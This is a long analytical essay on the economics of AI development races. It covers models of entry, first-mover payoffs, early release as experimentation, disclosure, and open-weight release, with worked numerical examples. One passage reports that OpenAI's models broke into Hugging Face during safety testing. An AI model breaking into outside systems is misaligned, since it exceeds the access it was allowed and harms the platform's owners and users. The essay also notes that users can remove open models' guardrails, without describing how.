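All these models start with a given number of developers. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) ask who would choose to take part when even losers must pay for their research. They assume each team tries to maximize its chance of reaching AGI, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 and a team working alone succeeds with probability 0.4*x*/(4 + *x*) if it makes *x* units of effort at a cost of 5 each. The team makes four units of effort, so it spends 20, has a 20 percent chance of success and breaks even. A rival with the same technology but 20 percent higher costs would lose money at any level of effort, so it stays out.

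In Naudé and Dimitri's model, only the strongest team takes part, or several teams if they are exactly equal. They inferred that the number of serious competitors would remain small, at perhaps half a dozen, which still looks about right. They were less accurate about which companies would lead. They pointed to Amazon, IBM and Google as the leaders in patents, but only Google is among the three companies that have led Epoch's index since 2024.

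The strongest team's motives also affect entry. If it maximized profit instead of its chance of success, it would spend only about 8 in this example, which would allow the more expensive rival to enter. A company whose shareholders press it to make money might therefore race less hard but face more competitors.

Naudé and Dimitri propose a second prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. Suppose this prize is worth 40 and the team wins it with probability 0.5*x*/(4 + *x*). The team then doubles its effort, spending 40, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 20 to 27 percent. Their printed formula would give 40 percent, because it treats the value of the second prize as extra chance of AGI. They hope the additional spending will produce a better and safer system, but their model does not separate safety research from capability research. They acknowledge that a second prize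 makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent.

They also propose a tax on the winner that is higher for a more dangerous AGI. In the example, a 25 percent tax would cut spending from 20 to 10, and a 50 percent tax would keep the team out of the race. The two proposals have opposite effects on spending, although both reduce the difference between full and partial success.

Combining the two can leave spending unchanged. If a tax of 50 on AGI pays for the second prize of 40, the government collects and pays out an expected 10, and the team still spends 20. When only one team is active, it has no rival to overtake, so its spending depends on the total expected reward and not on how that reward is divided.

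### The money left for safety

A policy that lowers the first-mover payoff can change both the size of a lab's budget and the share that goes to safety. Gan's model includes the pressure to hurry but holds each lab's resources fixed. Real labs raise money from investors who hope for a large return, and those investors would probably contribute less if the prize were smaller.

Suppose a lab spends 5 percent of a budget of 100 on safety. If a policy reduces the pressure to hurry, the lab might raise this share to 8 percent. With the same budget, safety spending rises from 5 to 8, but if investors withdraw half the money, it falls to 4. The lab would also spend less on capability, so it could still be safer overall, especially if safety work mainly needs time. Safety research that needs large computers or access to advanced models would be set back more.

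Dividing the prize more evenly is less likely to leave the industry short of funds than shrinking it, because the total reward stays the same. But it could keep more developers in the race, because losers would get more. In Gan's model, cutting the prize share from a half to a quarter lowers the hurdle for three labs from 8.25 to 4.5 percent a month. If the better terms for losers attracted two more labs, the hurdle would be 5 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 4 × 0.25, or 8.75 percent. Five labs with the smaller first-mover payoff would then race slightly harder than three labs with the larger one. Gan also considers a case where each lab carries a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle for five labs would then be only 5.25 percent, but any of five labs, rather than three, could cause a disaster.

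## Early release as an experiment others can learn from

In Gan's model, a slower race is safer because safety research continues in the meantime. But some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a system, so developers won't find them if they all wait. A smaller first-mover payoff might therefore prevent useful experiments as well as reckless releases. Choi and colleagues include both possibilities in one game, so their game is a good test of the premise that slowing down improves safety.

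### Two firms, two periods

Two firms each have an AI system that is unsafe with probability *λ*. A firm can release its system in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing and decide in the second whether to release. A firm that serves the whole market with a safe system earns 1 per period. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the firm pays a liability *L*. Firms that release together split both the market and the liability. Payoffs in the second period count *δ* times as much as those in the first.

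Releasing a system reveals to everyone whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws its system if it proves unsafe. A test detects the fault in an unsafe system with probability *β* and never flags a safe system as unsafe. Each firm keeps its test results private. The correlation *ρ* measures how much the two firms' systems share the same risks. If *ρ* is 1, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, so one firm's release also reveals whether its rival's system is safe.

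A firm that releases alone has the whole market in the first period. If its system is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, at least one half, when its rival enters in the second period. Lowering *k* reduces the first-mover payoff but can't remove it, because even when *k* is one half, the early firm has had a period without competition.

When *ρ* is 1, each firm can expect

Both release early: ½[(1 − *λ*)(1 + *δ*) − *λL*]

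Release alone: (1 − *λ*)(1 + *δk*) − *λL*

Wait while the rival releases: *δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *k*)

Both wait: ½*δ*[(1 − *λ*) − *λL*(1 − *β*²)]

The last line assumes that a firm releases its system after a clean test, which is the better choice in the examples below. It contains *β*² because an unsafe system stays off the market only if both firms' tests find the fault.

A firm has two reasons to release early. The incentive to pre-empt is what it gains by releasing early when its rival waits (the second line minus the fourth). The fear of missing out is what it gains by releasing early when its rival does too (the first line minus the third).

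### When a smaller lead prevents a wasteful rush

Suppose that tests are perfect, the systems share all their risks and both periods count equally. The firms then learn nothing from early release that they would not learn from a test. The chance that the systems are unsafe is 30 percent, and the liability is 3. The table gives each firm's expected payoff, multiplied by 100.

| Early firm's later share, *k* | Rival waits: release | Rival waits: wait | Rival releases: release | Rival releases: wait | Outcome |
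|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 35 | 25 | 7 | Both release early |
| 70% | 29 | 35 | 25 | 21 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 60% | 22 | 35 | 25 | 28 | Both wait |

With a share of 90 percent, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each gets 25, although each would get 35 if both waited, so this is a race to the bottom. The incentive to pre-empt disappears when the share falls below 79 percent, but the fear of missing out lasts until it falls below 64 percent. Between these values, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 70 percent, it releases early only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do so.

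Early release loses money in the first period here, but a firm that releases alongside its rival bears only half of that loss. The fear of missing out is therefore harder to remove than the desire to start a rush, and the first-mover payoff may have to be cut well below the level at which no firm wants to start one.

The rush is more likely when the firms' systems are similar. An early lead is valuable only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to hold off. With a 30 percent chance of a fault, both systems are safe 70 percent of the time if they share all their risks, but only 49 percent of the time if their risks are independent. In the 90 percent row, if the risks were independent, a firm would be very slightly worse off pre-empting a rival that waited. Open release can make systems more alike, so it may strengthen the pressure to rush even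 as it reduces *k*.

### When a smaller lead prevents a useful experiment

Now suppose that tests find only 75 percent of unsafe systems and that the chance of a fault is 33 percent. Everything else is the same.

| Early firm's later share, *k* | Rival waits: release | Rival waits: wait | Rival releases: release | Rival releases: wait | Outcome | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.3 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 6.7 | Both release early | 35.0 |
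| 70% | 14.9 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.1 | One releases early | 35.0 |
| 60% | 8.2 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 26.8 | Both wait | 23.7 |

Early release by both firms now raises their joint profit, from 23.7 to 35, because it keeps them from selling an unsafe system in the second period. When the share is 70 percent, one firm releases early and the other learns from the result. Joint profit stays at 35 because a second release of a system with the same risks would add no information. If the risks were only partly the same, the second release would usually add some. When the share falls below about 65 percent, neither firm is willing to go first, so the experiment doesn't happen.

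In this example, a moderate cut in the first-mover payoff therefore doesn't hurt the firms, while a deeper one costs them a third of their profit. A larger reward for winning the market could bring the experiment back, but so could a payment from the rival. At 60 percent, a firm that went first would lose 3.6 compared with waiting, while its rival would gain 15, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. A government could also subsidize the first release on the condition that the firm publish what it learned.

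In their general analysis, Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to one period's profit and let the correlation and the quality of testing vary. If the chance of a fault is between one half and two thirds, raising *k* changes the possible error from too few firms releasing early to too many. Above two thirds, *k* no longer affects which error is possible. Above about 73 percent, no firm releases early, which is also what the firms would choose if they coordinated.

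### What better testing would change

The experiment lost when both firms wait is valuable largely because the firms don't share test results. Their tests are imperfect, so if both wait, an unsafe system still reaches the market 44 percent of the time, because only one firm has to miss a fault. If they pooled their results, an unsafe system would be released only when both tests missed the fault, which happens 6 percent of the time. Waiting would then be worth 61 to the firms together, compared with 35 for early release. Even if both tests always missed the same faults, waiting would be worth 42.

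These figures show a limitation of Choi and colleagues' benchmark, which lets firms coordinate on whether to release early but not on what to do after testing. A single owner of both firms would pool the tests and wait. Early release looks useful in the example partly because it substitutes for cooperation that the firms could achieve in another way.

Early release can still be better than pooled testing. If each test found only 40 percent of unsafe systems, pooled testing would be worth 31 and early release 35. But with *k* at 60 percent, neither firm would go first, because releasing alone would bring 8 and waiting together nearly 16. A smaller first-mover payoff is therefore most likely to prevent useful experimentation when tests are poor, even if firms share everything they find.

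Better tests can also turn useful early releases into a race to the bottom, because they can make waiting better for the two firms together without making it better for either firm alone. In the example with imperfect tests, with *k* at 90 percent, early release by both firms maximizes their joint profit as long as tests find fewer than 82 percent of unsafe systems. Between 82 and 95 percent, both would do better if both waited, but each still gains by releasing early. Above 95 percent, each firm does best by matching the other, so both waiting and both releasing early are equilibria.

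The model treats the quality of testing as fixed, but competition may lower it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers say they now get far less time to study models before release. If shorter tests found 60 percent of unsafe systems instead of 75, the value of waiting would fall from 11.8 to 1.8 for each firm. One firm would then release early even with *k* at 60 percent, so hurried testing can make early release look like the only way to learn.

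Tests may also be dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Choi and colleagues assume that testing does no harm. In the example with perfect tests, if firms that release early skip the tests, waiting would lose its advantage if testing an unsafe system cost each firm a ninth of the full liability. We can't estimate the usual cost from one incident, but it is clearly not always zero.

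### Who pays for a failed experiment

Joint profit leaves out customers and bystanders. Let *C* be what consumers gain from a safe system in each period, and *D* the total damage from an unsafe one, including the part that the firm pays for. In the example with imperfect tests, early release is better for society than waiting only if

*D* < 3.6(1 + *C*).

Suppose consumers gain as much as the firms do, so *C* is 1 and the limit is 7.2. If the damage is 5, early release is worth 103 to society and waiting is worth 62, on the same scale as the tables. If *k* is then cut from 90 to 60 percent, society loses a useful experiment. If the damage is 8, early release is worth only 4 and waiting is worth 18.5, so the same cut helps society although it lowers the firms' profits.

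Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the damage is large enough and the second period does not count far more than the first, society does best if neither firm releases early, because early release exposes people to every unsafe system and waiting exposes them only to those that testing misses. If the second period counted for much more (a *δ* above about 2.3 in the example), the harm from unsafe systems released later could outweigh the harm from early release.

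For catastrophic risks, then, losing the experiment mainly hurts the firms. But if *C* is 1 and damage exceeds 9.3, even release after a clean test is worse for society than no release. Lowering *k* would not stop that later release, although an approval rule could.

Liability can also prevent early release without changing the first-mover payoff. Choi and colleagues recommend setting *L* at *D*/(1 + *C*), so that firms bear the same share of the harm as they receive of the benefit. If *D* is 8 and *C* is 1, this makes liability 4 instead of 3, which is enough to make both firms wait even when *k* is 90 percent. Liability works only if firms can pay it, and they would be unable to after the worst disasters.

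The result also depends on a firm bearing none of the loss from its rival's mistakes. The hazard would be shared if the same total loss of 3 fell equally on both firms, whichever of them released an unsafe system. In the example with perfect tests and *k* at 60 percent, a firm that released alone would then get 67, because it would have the first-period market to itself and bear only half the loss. If both waited, each would still get 35. Both firms would release early and get 25, even if *k* were 50 percent.

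With imperfect tests, both firms would also release early at any *k* because they share the hazard, so no experiment would be lost. A smaller first-mover payoff is therefore most likely to discourage experimentation when the costs of an accident fall mostly on the company responsible, as when a faulty product brings lawsuits. It is less likely to do so when a disaster would hurt every developer, but in that case reducing *k* may not prevent premature release either.

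### Free-riding on other people's trials

Economists studied the temptation to let others experiment long before they applied the idea to AI. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analyzed players who repeatedly divide their effort between a familiar option and a new one of unknown quality. A "bandit" is a slot machine, the standard image for such choices. Their examples include health authorities deciding how many patients should receive a new drug. A good drug eventually produces a clear success, which everyone sees, while a bad one never does. The longer the trials go without a success, the more pessimistic all the authorities become.

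If *N* authorities cooperate, they should stop when their confidence that the drug is good falls to

*μs* / [(*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*],

where *s* is the payoff from the old drug, *g* is the average payoff from a good new one, and *μ* is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good drug produces successes. With invented values of 1 for *s*, 2 for *g* and 1 for *μ*, a single authority stops at 33 percent, two that cooperate stop at 25 percent, and five stop at 14 percent. More authorities should be more persistent because each success helps them all.

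Keller and colleagues find that when each authority acts for itself, all of them give up at the point where a single authority would. If they begin 50 percent confident that the drug is good, and it is, five cooperating authorities would wrongly abandon it about 17 percent of the time, while five acting separately would do so 50 percent of the time. Adding authorities doesn't help, since each one relies on the others to do the testing.

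Later work makes this result look less inevitable. Keller and colleagues themselves show that players who take turns in ever smaller steps can learn nearly as much as they should, though too slowly. Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, let the bad option pay off occasionally too, and find that a player may experiment longer to encourage others to continue. Hörner (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, shows that fully efficient cooperation is possible in related games if payoffs also fluctuate continuously and players can use a wider range of strategies. Companies that watch one another for years might achieve similar cooperation.

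The health authorities also aren't competing for a market. One authority's success takes nothing from the others, so none has a reason to be first. A first-mover payoff compensates the player that experiments, which is why the experiment still happens at moderate values of *k* in the example with imperfect tests.

### Dividing a prize for discovery

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) ask in *Contests for Experimentation* whether a sponsor who wants an innovation should give the whole prize to the first success or share it among everyone who succeeds by a deadline. In their model, nobody knows at the start whether the innovation is possible, and contestants grow discouraged as attempts fail.

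This example uses invented numbers for their two-period version. Two contestants compete for a prize of 100. The innovation is possible with probability one half, and if it is, each attempt succeeds half the time. An attempt costs 10. The table shows whether a contestant that failed in the first period will try again, given that both tried in that period. For the public rules, the figures cover the case where the contestant knows its rival has failed too.

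| Division of the prize | Are successes announced at once? | Expected reward from a second attempt | Does a contestant try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success takes all | Yes | 7.5 | No |
| Shared by all who succeed | Yes | 7.5 | No |
| First success takes all | No | 6.3 | No |
| Shared by all who succeed | No | 10.4 | Yes |

If both contestants fail and learn of each other's failure, each thinks the innovation has only a 20 percent chance of being possible and gives up. If results are secret, a contestant that has failed can still hope that its rival has succeeded, which would mean that the innovation is possible. That hope is a reason to keep trying only if the prize is shared, because otherwise the rival would already have won all of it. If the innovation is possible, the contestants find it 75 percent of the time when the first success is made public and wins the whole prize, and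 94 percent of the time when results are secret and the prize is shared. Neither secrecy nor sharing alone would keep both contestants trying after both had failed.

Sharing the prize while announcing successes also encourages free-riding. If each contestant expects the other to try in the first period, either can raise its average earnings from 7.5 to 8.75 by secretly holding back until it sees the other's result.

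Halac and colleagues prove that when successes are public, no way of sharing the prize produces more innovation than giving it all to the first contestant to succeed. In their full model with two contestants, keeping results secret and splitting the prize equally does better if half the prize would still be worth trying for after a rival had succeeded.

Because AI releases are public, this theory gives little reason to expect that dividing the rewards more evenly would increase experimentation. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, because if a developer hides a dangerous fault, its rivals may release systems with the same fault. The sponsor in these contests always benefits from more experimentation, because it values only the first success and loses nothing when an attempt fails. More experimentation with AI releases may not benefit the public, because a failed release can harm people.

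### When firms disclose what they know

Sharing test results helped the firms in the example with imperfect tests, but disclosure can also speed up a race. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that receive separate signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. If signals are private, a firm that is first has to wonder whether its rival held back because it had bad news. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that this winner's curse makes firms wait for stronger evidence.

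The example with imperfect tests shows the size of this effect. A firm whose own test is clean puts the chance of a fault at 11 percent. If its rival discloses that its test was also clean, that estimate drops to 3 percent and the firm has less reason to delay. If the rival discloses that its test found a fault, the firm knows that its own system is unsafe too and stops the project.

Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that requiring everyone to disclose more may backfire, especially if competition is severe. When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, they compete away all their gains, and disclosure makes no difference to welfare. But Choi and colleagues point out that this theory leaves out safety and harm to society. It therefore omits the public benefit of a warning that stops a rival from releasing an unsafe system. For faults that could hurt many people, the case for sharing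 test results seems stronger than it would be if only the effects on investment mattered.

### Whether a release can be undone

An early release is a useful experiment only if its damage can be contained. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period with no further harm. They note that if withdrawal were impossible, a single firm would gain nothing from the information an early release provides, because it could not act on what it learned.

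Suppose a withdrawn system in the example with imperfect tests keeps doing some damage in the second period, and the firms pay for it. Early release is then better for them than waiting only if this later damage is less than about 11 percent of the original. If the damage repeats in full, the firms together lose 64 by releasing early, and no reasonable first-mover share would lead them to do it.

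If the firms pay only for damage in the first period, their choices stay the same but the consequences for society change. With *C* at 1 and *D* at 5, early release is worth 103 to society if the firms can undo it and −62 if the damage repeats in the second period. Waiting is worth 62 in both cases. Cutting *k* from 90 to 60 percent therefore leaves society worse off by 41 if releases are reversible and better off by 124 if they are not. These figures ignore damage after the second period, which would also reduce the value of a late release that proved unsafe.

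How far an AI release can be reversed depends on the harm. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall model weights that others have copied or undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. The assumption that a release can be reversed is much more realistic for a fault that produces bad advice than for one that helps someone build a weapon.

Choi and colleagues discuss two studies of how quickly society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and speeding up later. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that whether to delay AI until its harms are fully understood depends on how people learn about the harms and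 whether they can reverse them. People learn nothing by waiting if a fault only appears in use, but the case for waiting is much stronger if laboratory tests can reveal the fault or the damage is permanent.

A limited release could provide some of the benefits of both approaches. Choi and colleagues allow only full release or none, but their example can be extended. Suppose a firm releases its system to a tenth of the market, with a tenth of the usual profit and liability, and still learns for certain whether it is safe. Even if this earns it no lead, so that *k* is one half, the firm can expect about 30, compared with 11.8 if both firms wait, so it would run the experiment without a lasting first-mover advantage.

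A smaller reward for being first therefore mainly discourages experiments in which a firm has to expose the whole market to find a fault. Small trials are good at revealing common faults, but they are much less likely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million uses, or one that arises only when many organizations depend on the same system. To find those faults, a firm may have to take a large risk, and its rivals will have good reason to let it go first.

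## Open release of models and findings

Open release should lower the reward for being first, because latecomers can start from what the leader has learned. Whether it also makes the race safer depends on what the developer publishes, how soon, and whether its rivals publish too.

### Weights, methods and safety work

Published model weights are a finished product that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt or build paid services on, so releasing them lowers the price that other developers can charge for a model of similar quality. Weights are less help to a rival that wants to build a better model, because that requires capability findings, such as training methods and the results of failed experiments. Publishing these findings brings the runner-up closer to the leader in research as well as in sales.

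Published safety findings mainly reduce the work that caution takes. If one lab publishes a quick test for a dangerous fault, every lab can run it without spending weeks inventing its own, but the first lab to release a model still takes the larger share of the market. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided that it does not reveal too much else. Labs may lose part of the benefit by racing faster, as they do in Gan's model.

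### Publishing every finding at once

Gan's most favorable result for openness concerns capability findings. Suppose the three labs in the takeoff race publish every such finding immediately. They then share one frontier, and its speed depends on their average research share, *z*. All of them finish after *T*(*z*) months, and each wins the prize with probability 1/*N*, so a lab can expect

exp(−*H*(*z*) − *rT*(*z*)) × (*B* + *Π*/*N*).

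Here *H* is the cumulative hazard, *r* is the discount rate, *B* is the business that every lab keeps and *Π* is the prize. The first factor is the same for every lab and the industry as a whole, and no lab can change the second. Each lab therefore wants the same pace that a common rule would set.

When labs share a frontier, research that saves one lab a month saves every lab a month. A lab that hurries no longer improves its odds of winning, so it gains only 0.25 percent, from earlier income, while the hazard rises by the full amount instead of a third of it. The threshold for accepting another month of delay therefore falls from 8.25 percent to 0.25 percent.

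Openness would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent, the same as under a common rule in Gan's calibration. The chance would be 12 percent if the labs kept separate frontiers and a lottery decided who won the prize.

Sharing could slow the labs even if they thought the danger was small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5 percent, another month of delay lowers the hazard by 0.31 percent. That is too little to slow labs that face the lottery's hurdle of 0.75 percent, but enough to at least somewhat slow labs that share everything.

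Gan assumes that a lab spends nothing on research and that research affects it only by changing the date of arrival and the danger. In practice, the lab that does the research pays for it, and the others benefit for free. Suppose an advance costs 2 to produce and is worth 1 to each of three labs. Together the labs would gain 3, but none would pay for it alone. Complete openness could therefore stop useful research as well as reckless haste.

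Bostrom approaches the same problem through the economics of innovation. A rule that forces developers to share their ideas lets more people use them but reduces the income that funds new ones. Developers would still have some reasons to invest, because a company can profit from a short head start while others work out how to copy it, and talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom finds the effect of compulsory openness on the speed of progress ambiguous. One developer's voluntary openness probably speeds up progress, because its rivals can use the findings while keeping their own private.

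### Late, partial and one-sided sharing

Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals, but does not calculate how much each matters.

Even a short delay in publishing could matter a lot, because progress in Gan's race accelerates. At full speed, the labs cover the second half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months. A lab that published three months late would finish before its rivals had seen any of its findings from that half. With a three-month head start on two level rivals, it would win the prize 38.5 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, raising its expected payoff by almost 8 percent. Publication would still prevent a year-long lead, but the labs would have good reason to race for the last few months.

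Gan's formulas extend to the case where labs keep some findings private. Suppose a fraction *f* of every lab's findings becomes public at once. Private findings bring only their owner's arrival forward, while public ones bring everyone's forward together. The hurdle is then a weighted average of the two earlier figures:

(1 − *f*) × 8.25 + *f* × 0.25 percent a month.

The table pairs this formula with the outcomes that Gan reports for the same hurdles.

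| Share of findings that labs publish | Hurdle, percent a month | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25 | 18 months | 75% |
| 47% | 4.5 | 29 months | 49% |
| 69% | 2.75 | 37 months | 33% |
| 94% | 0.75 | 55 months | 12% |
| All | 0.25 | 69 months | 6% |

In this calculation, even partial openness helps, and the benefit grows gradually as openness increases. But the percentages measure how much the findings speed up research, not how many papers are published. A lab that chooses what to publish will keep back the findings that give it the largest advantage, so it could publish nine papers out of ten and still hold most of its lead.

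A foreign lab that reads other labs' research without publishing its own is a harder problem. Its research speeds up only its own arrival, so it has the same reasons to hurry as in the original race, and it can combine its private work with everything the other labs publish. If the domestic labs slow down, they may lose to it. Gan notes that labs could share only with one another, but they would then have to keep foreign rivals out. Three competing companies would have to guard a common secret while employees move between them, and Bostrom describes such moves as an important way for ideas to spread.

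### A closer race

Bostrom is much less optimistic than Gan about openness in code and science. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are likely to reach the final stage of the race at about the same time. The leader may then have too little time to pause for safety work. Suppose some essential safety work takes six months and can start only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader eight months ahead can do this work and still come first, but if publication has cut its lead to two months, it must skip most of the work or let a rival overtake it.

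A close race also discourages precautions that make a system perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead might accept this handicap until researchers found a faster safe method, but a developer with rivals close behind probably could not.

Having more developers near the front also raises the chance that at least one is reckless. If each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 percent among three developers and 65 percent among ten.

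The safety formula in *Racing to the precipice*, Δ/*e* (the leader's lead divided by enmity), can be used to calculate how much larger the reward for second place must be to offset a shorter lead. If complete safety takes six months and the leader is two months ahead, Δ is one third. The formula then gives complete safety only if enmity is also one third or less, which means that the loser gets at least two-thirds as much as the winner. With a six-month lead, it gives complete safety even if the loser gets nothing.

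Gan and Bostrom make different assumptions about the end of the race. Gan's labs share every finding until they all finish together, so none can win by hurrying. In Bostrom's account, sharing lets the developers catch up with one another, but one can still win by skipping the final safety work. Bostrom's assumption seems more realistic for companies that can stop publishing whenever they like. A lab could share its research while the stakes are low and stop when they rise. Bostrom observes that such a policy would be worthless as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, because rivals would know the lab could change its mind.

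Some arrangements make second place more valuable without shortening the leader's lead. Bostrom suggests that developers could own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures. A company that owned part of the leader would gain from the leader's success without learning its methods, so the leader would still have time to pause.

### Shared code and shared faults

Open release may also make rival systems more alike. Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same template could all contain the same flaw. That similarity adds to the pressure to rush in the two-firm release game of Choi and colleagues. The later market lead that a firm gains by pre-empting its rival is worth

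*δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*)(*k* − ½).

In the earlier example with perfect tests, the second period counts as much as the first (*δ* = 1), the chance of a fault, *λ*, is 0.3, and the liability, *L*, is 3. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.7 and pay 0.9 in the first period, so it expects to lose 0.2. If the later lead is worth more than 0.2, neither firm can rely on the other to wait.

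| Early firm's later share, *k* | Correlation, *ρ* | Value of the later lead | Can both firms wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.196 | Yes |
| 80% | 0 | 0.147 | Yes |
| 80% | 1 | 0.210 | No |
| 75% | 1 | 0.175 | Yes |

Suppose open release cuts the early firm's share from 90 to 80 percent but also makes two unrelated systems identical in their risks. The value of the lead rises from 0.196 to 0.21, just above the limit of 0.2, so the policy starts a race to the bottom even though it reduces the early firm's share.

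This is an extreme case. With a share of 80 percent, the rush begins only if the correlation exceeds about 84 percent, and with a share below 79 percent, it doesn't begin at any correlation. Companies that adapt the same published weights could plausibly be that similar. Labs that use published methods to train their own models on their own data would probably share fewer faults.

### Sharing and experimentation in practice

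Evidence from biology suggests that openness can widen experimentation. In the late 1990s, agreements by the US National Institutes of Health made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked engineered mice to scientific papers and compared changes in follow-on research between mice covered by the agreements and mice that were not. Research with the covered mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of questions. New researchers entered the field, and Murray and colleagues found no drop in the creation of new engineered mice.

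That last finding may not carry over to AI companies. Academics build their careers on publications and citations, so a scientist whose mouse becomes popular gains when other researchers use it. A company whose model becomes free to use may lose its customers.

Sharing had a different effect in an experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They invited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, to spend two weeks on a problem from Harvard Medical School: writing a fast and accurate program for annotating genetic sequences. They divided the members at random into three groups of similar skill. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's programs until the end. In another, the whole group could see every program as soon as its author submitted it.

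| Outcome | Programs hidden until the end | Programs visible at once |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours of work reported | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 100 |

Immediate sharing reduced effort and variety but produced a much better winning program. Of the 33 people who submitted programs under this rule, 30 studied other people's work, and they looked at an average of 34 programs each. They soon focused on a few promising approaches and improved them together.

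The prizes also differed. The best program earned $500 a week when programs were hidden but $250 when they were visible, because half of the prize money then went to people whose earlier work the winners had used. The drop in effort could come from the smaller first prize, the ease of copying, or both. Chance may also have contributed to the differences, since only one group worked under each rule. A third group, which hid its programs in the first week and showed them in the second, fell between the other two in number of participants, submissions and approaches, and in best score. This offers some reassurance that the differences weren't due to chance alone.

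The two studies found opposite effects on variety, probably because the participants were sharing different things. An engineered mouse is a finished tool that scientists can use to study many questions, whereas the programmers were all working on one problem for one set of prizes. Publishing model weights is more like sharing the mouse, while publishing capability findings as they arrive, as Gan's result requires, is more like the contest and could lead the labs to pursue fewer approaches.

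Having fewer approaches did little harm in the contest because the same system scored every program automatically, so people could see which ones were worth copying. AI developers can score many capabilities in a similar way, but a safety test may miss faults. If labs adopt the same method and it only appears safe, they will all have the same hidden weakness.

### How far behind the open models are

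Frontier companies mostly keep their best weights private. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that are trying to catch up, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI found in 2026 that open models lagged the frontier by four months on average, or eight points on its capability index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

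The gap between open and closed models varies with the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

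These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap on a public test could then be nearly eight months in practice.

Openness in the present market is unlike that in Gan's model, where the leaders publish and nobody can get ahead. Today, followers publish while the leaders keep their lead, so the leaders can still gain by hurrying.

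An open model close behind may even make closed labs hurry more. Suppose a closed lab's monthly income is proportional to its lead over the best free model. A delay that lets the free model gain a month costs the lab a twelfth of its income if it is 12 months ahead, but a quarter if it is four months ahead. The absolute loss is the same, but a lab with the shorter lead has less to lose in a disaster, so, like Gan's labs, it would accept the delay only for a larger reduction in the danger.

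When a leading company publishes weights, it can choose a model that gives competitors little advantage. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and launched GPT-5 two days later. The open model scored about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, and was roughly level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January.

There is little direct evidence of how closed labs changed their prices or release dates in response to open competitors. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention, but a model that came out so soon must have been nearly ready already. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) maintain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, closed labs had little commercial reason to react.

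By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues thought that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They also described developers giving customers extra usage as competition increased, which amounts to a price cut. AI prices have fallen steeply since the end of 2024, but cheaper computing and competition among the closed labs may explain much of the fall. Closed labs may also have responded by releasing models sooner, the effect Bostrom feared.

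### Weights that nobody can recall

A serious objection to publishing weights is that it can't be undone. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) explains that users can remove an open model's guardrails. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. In the earlier release game, lasting damage was enough to make a useful experiment harmful.

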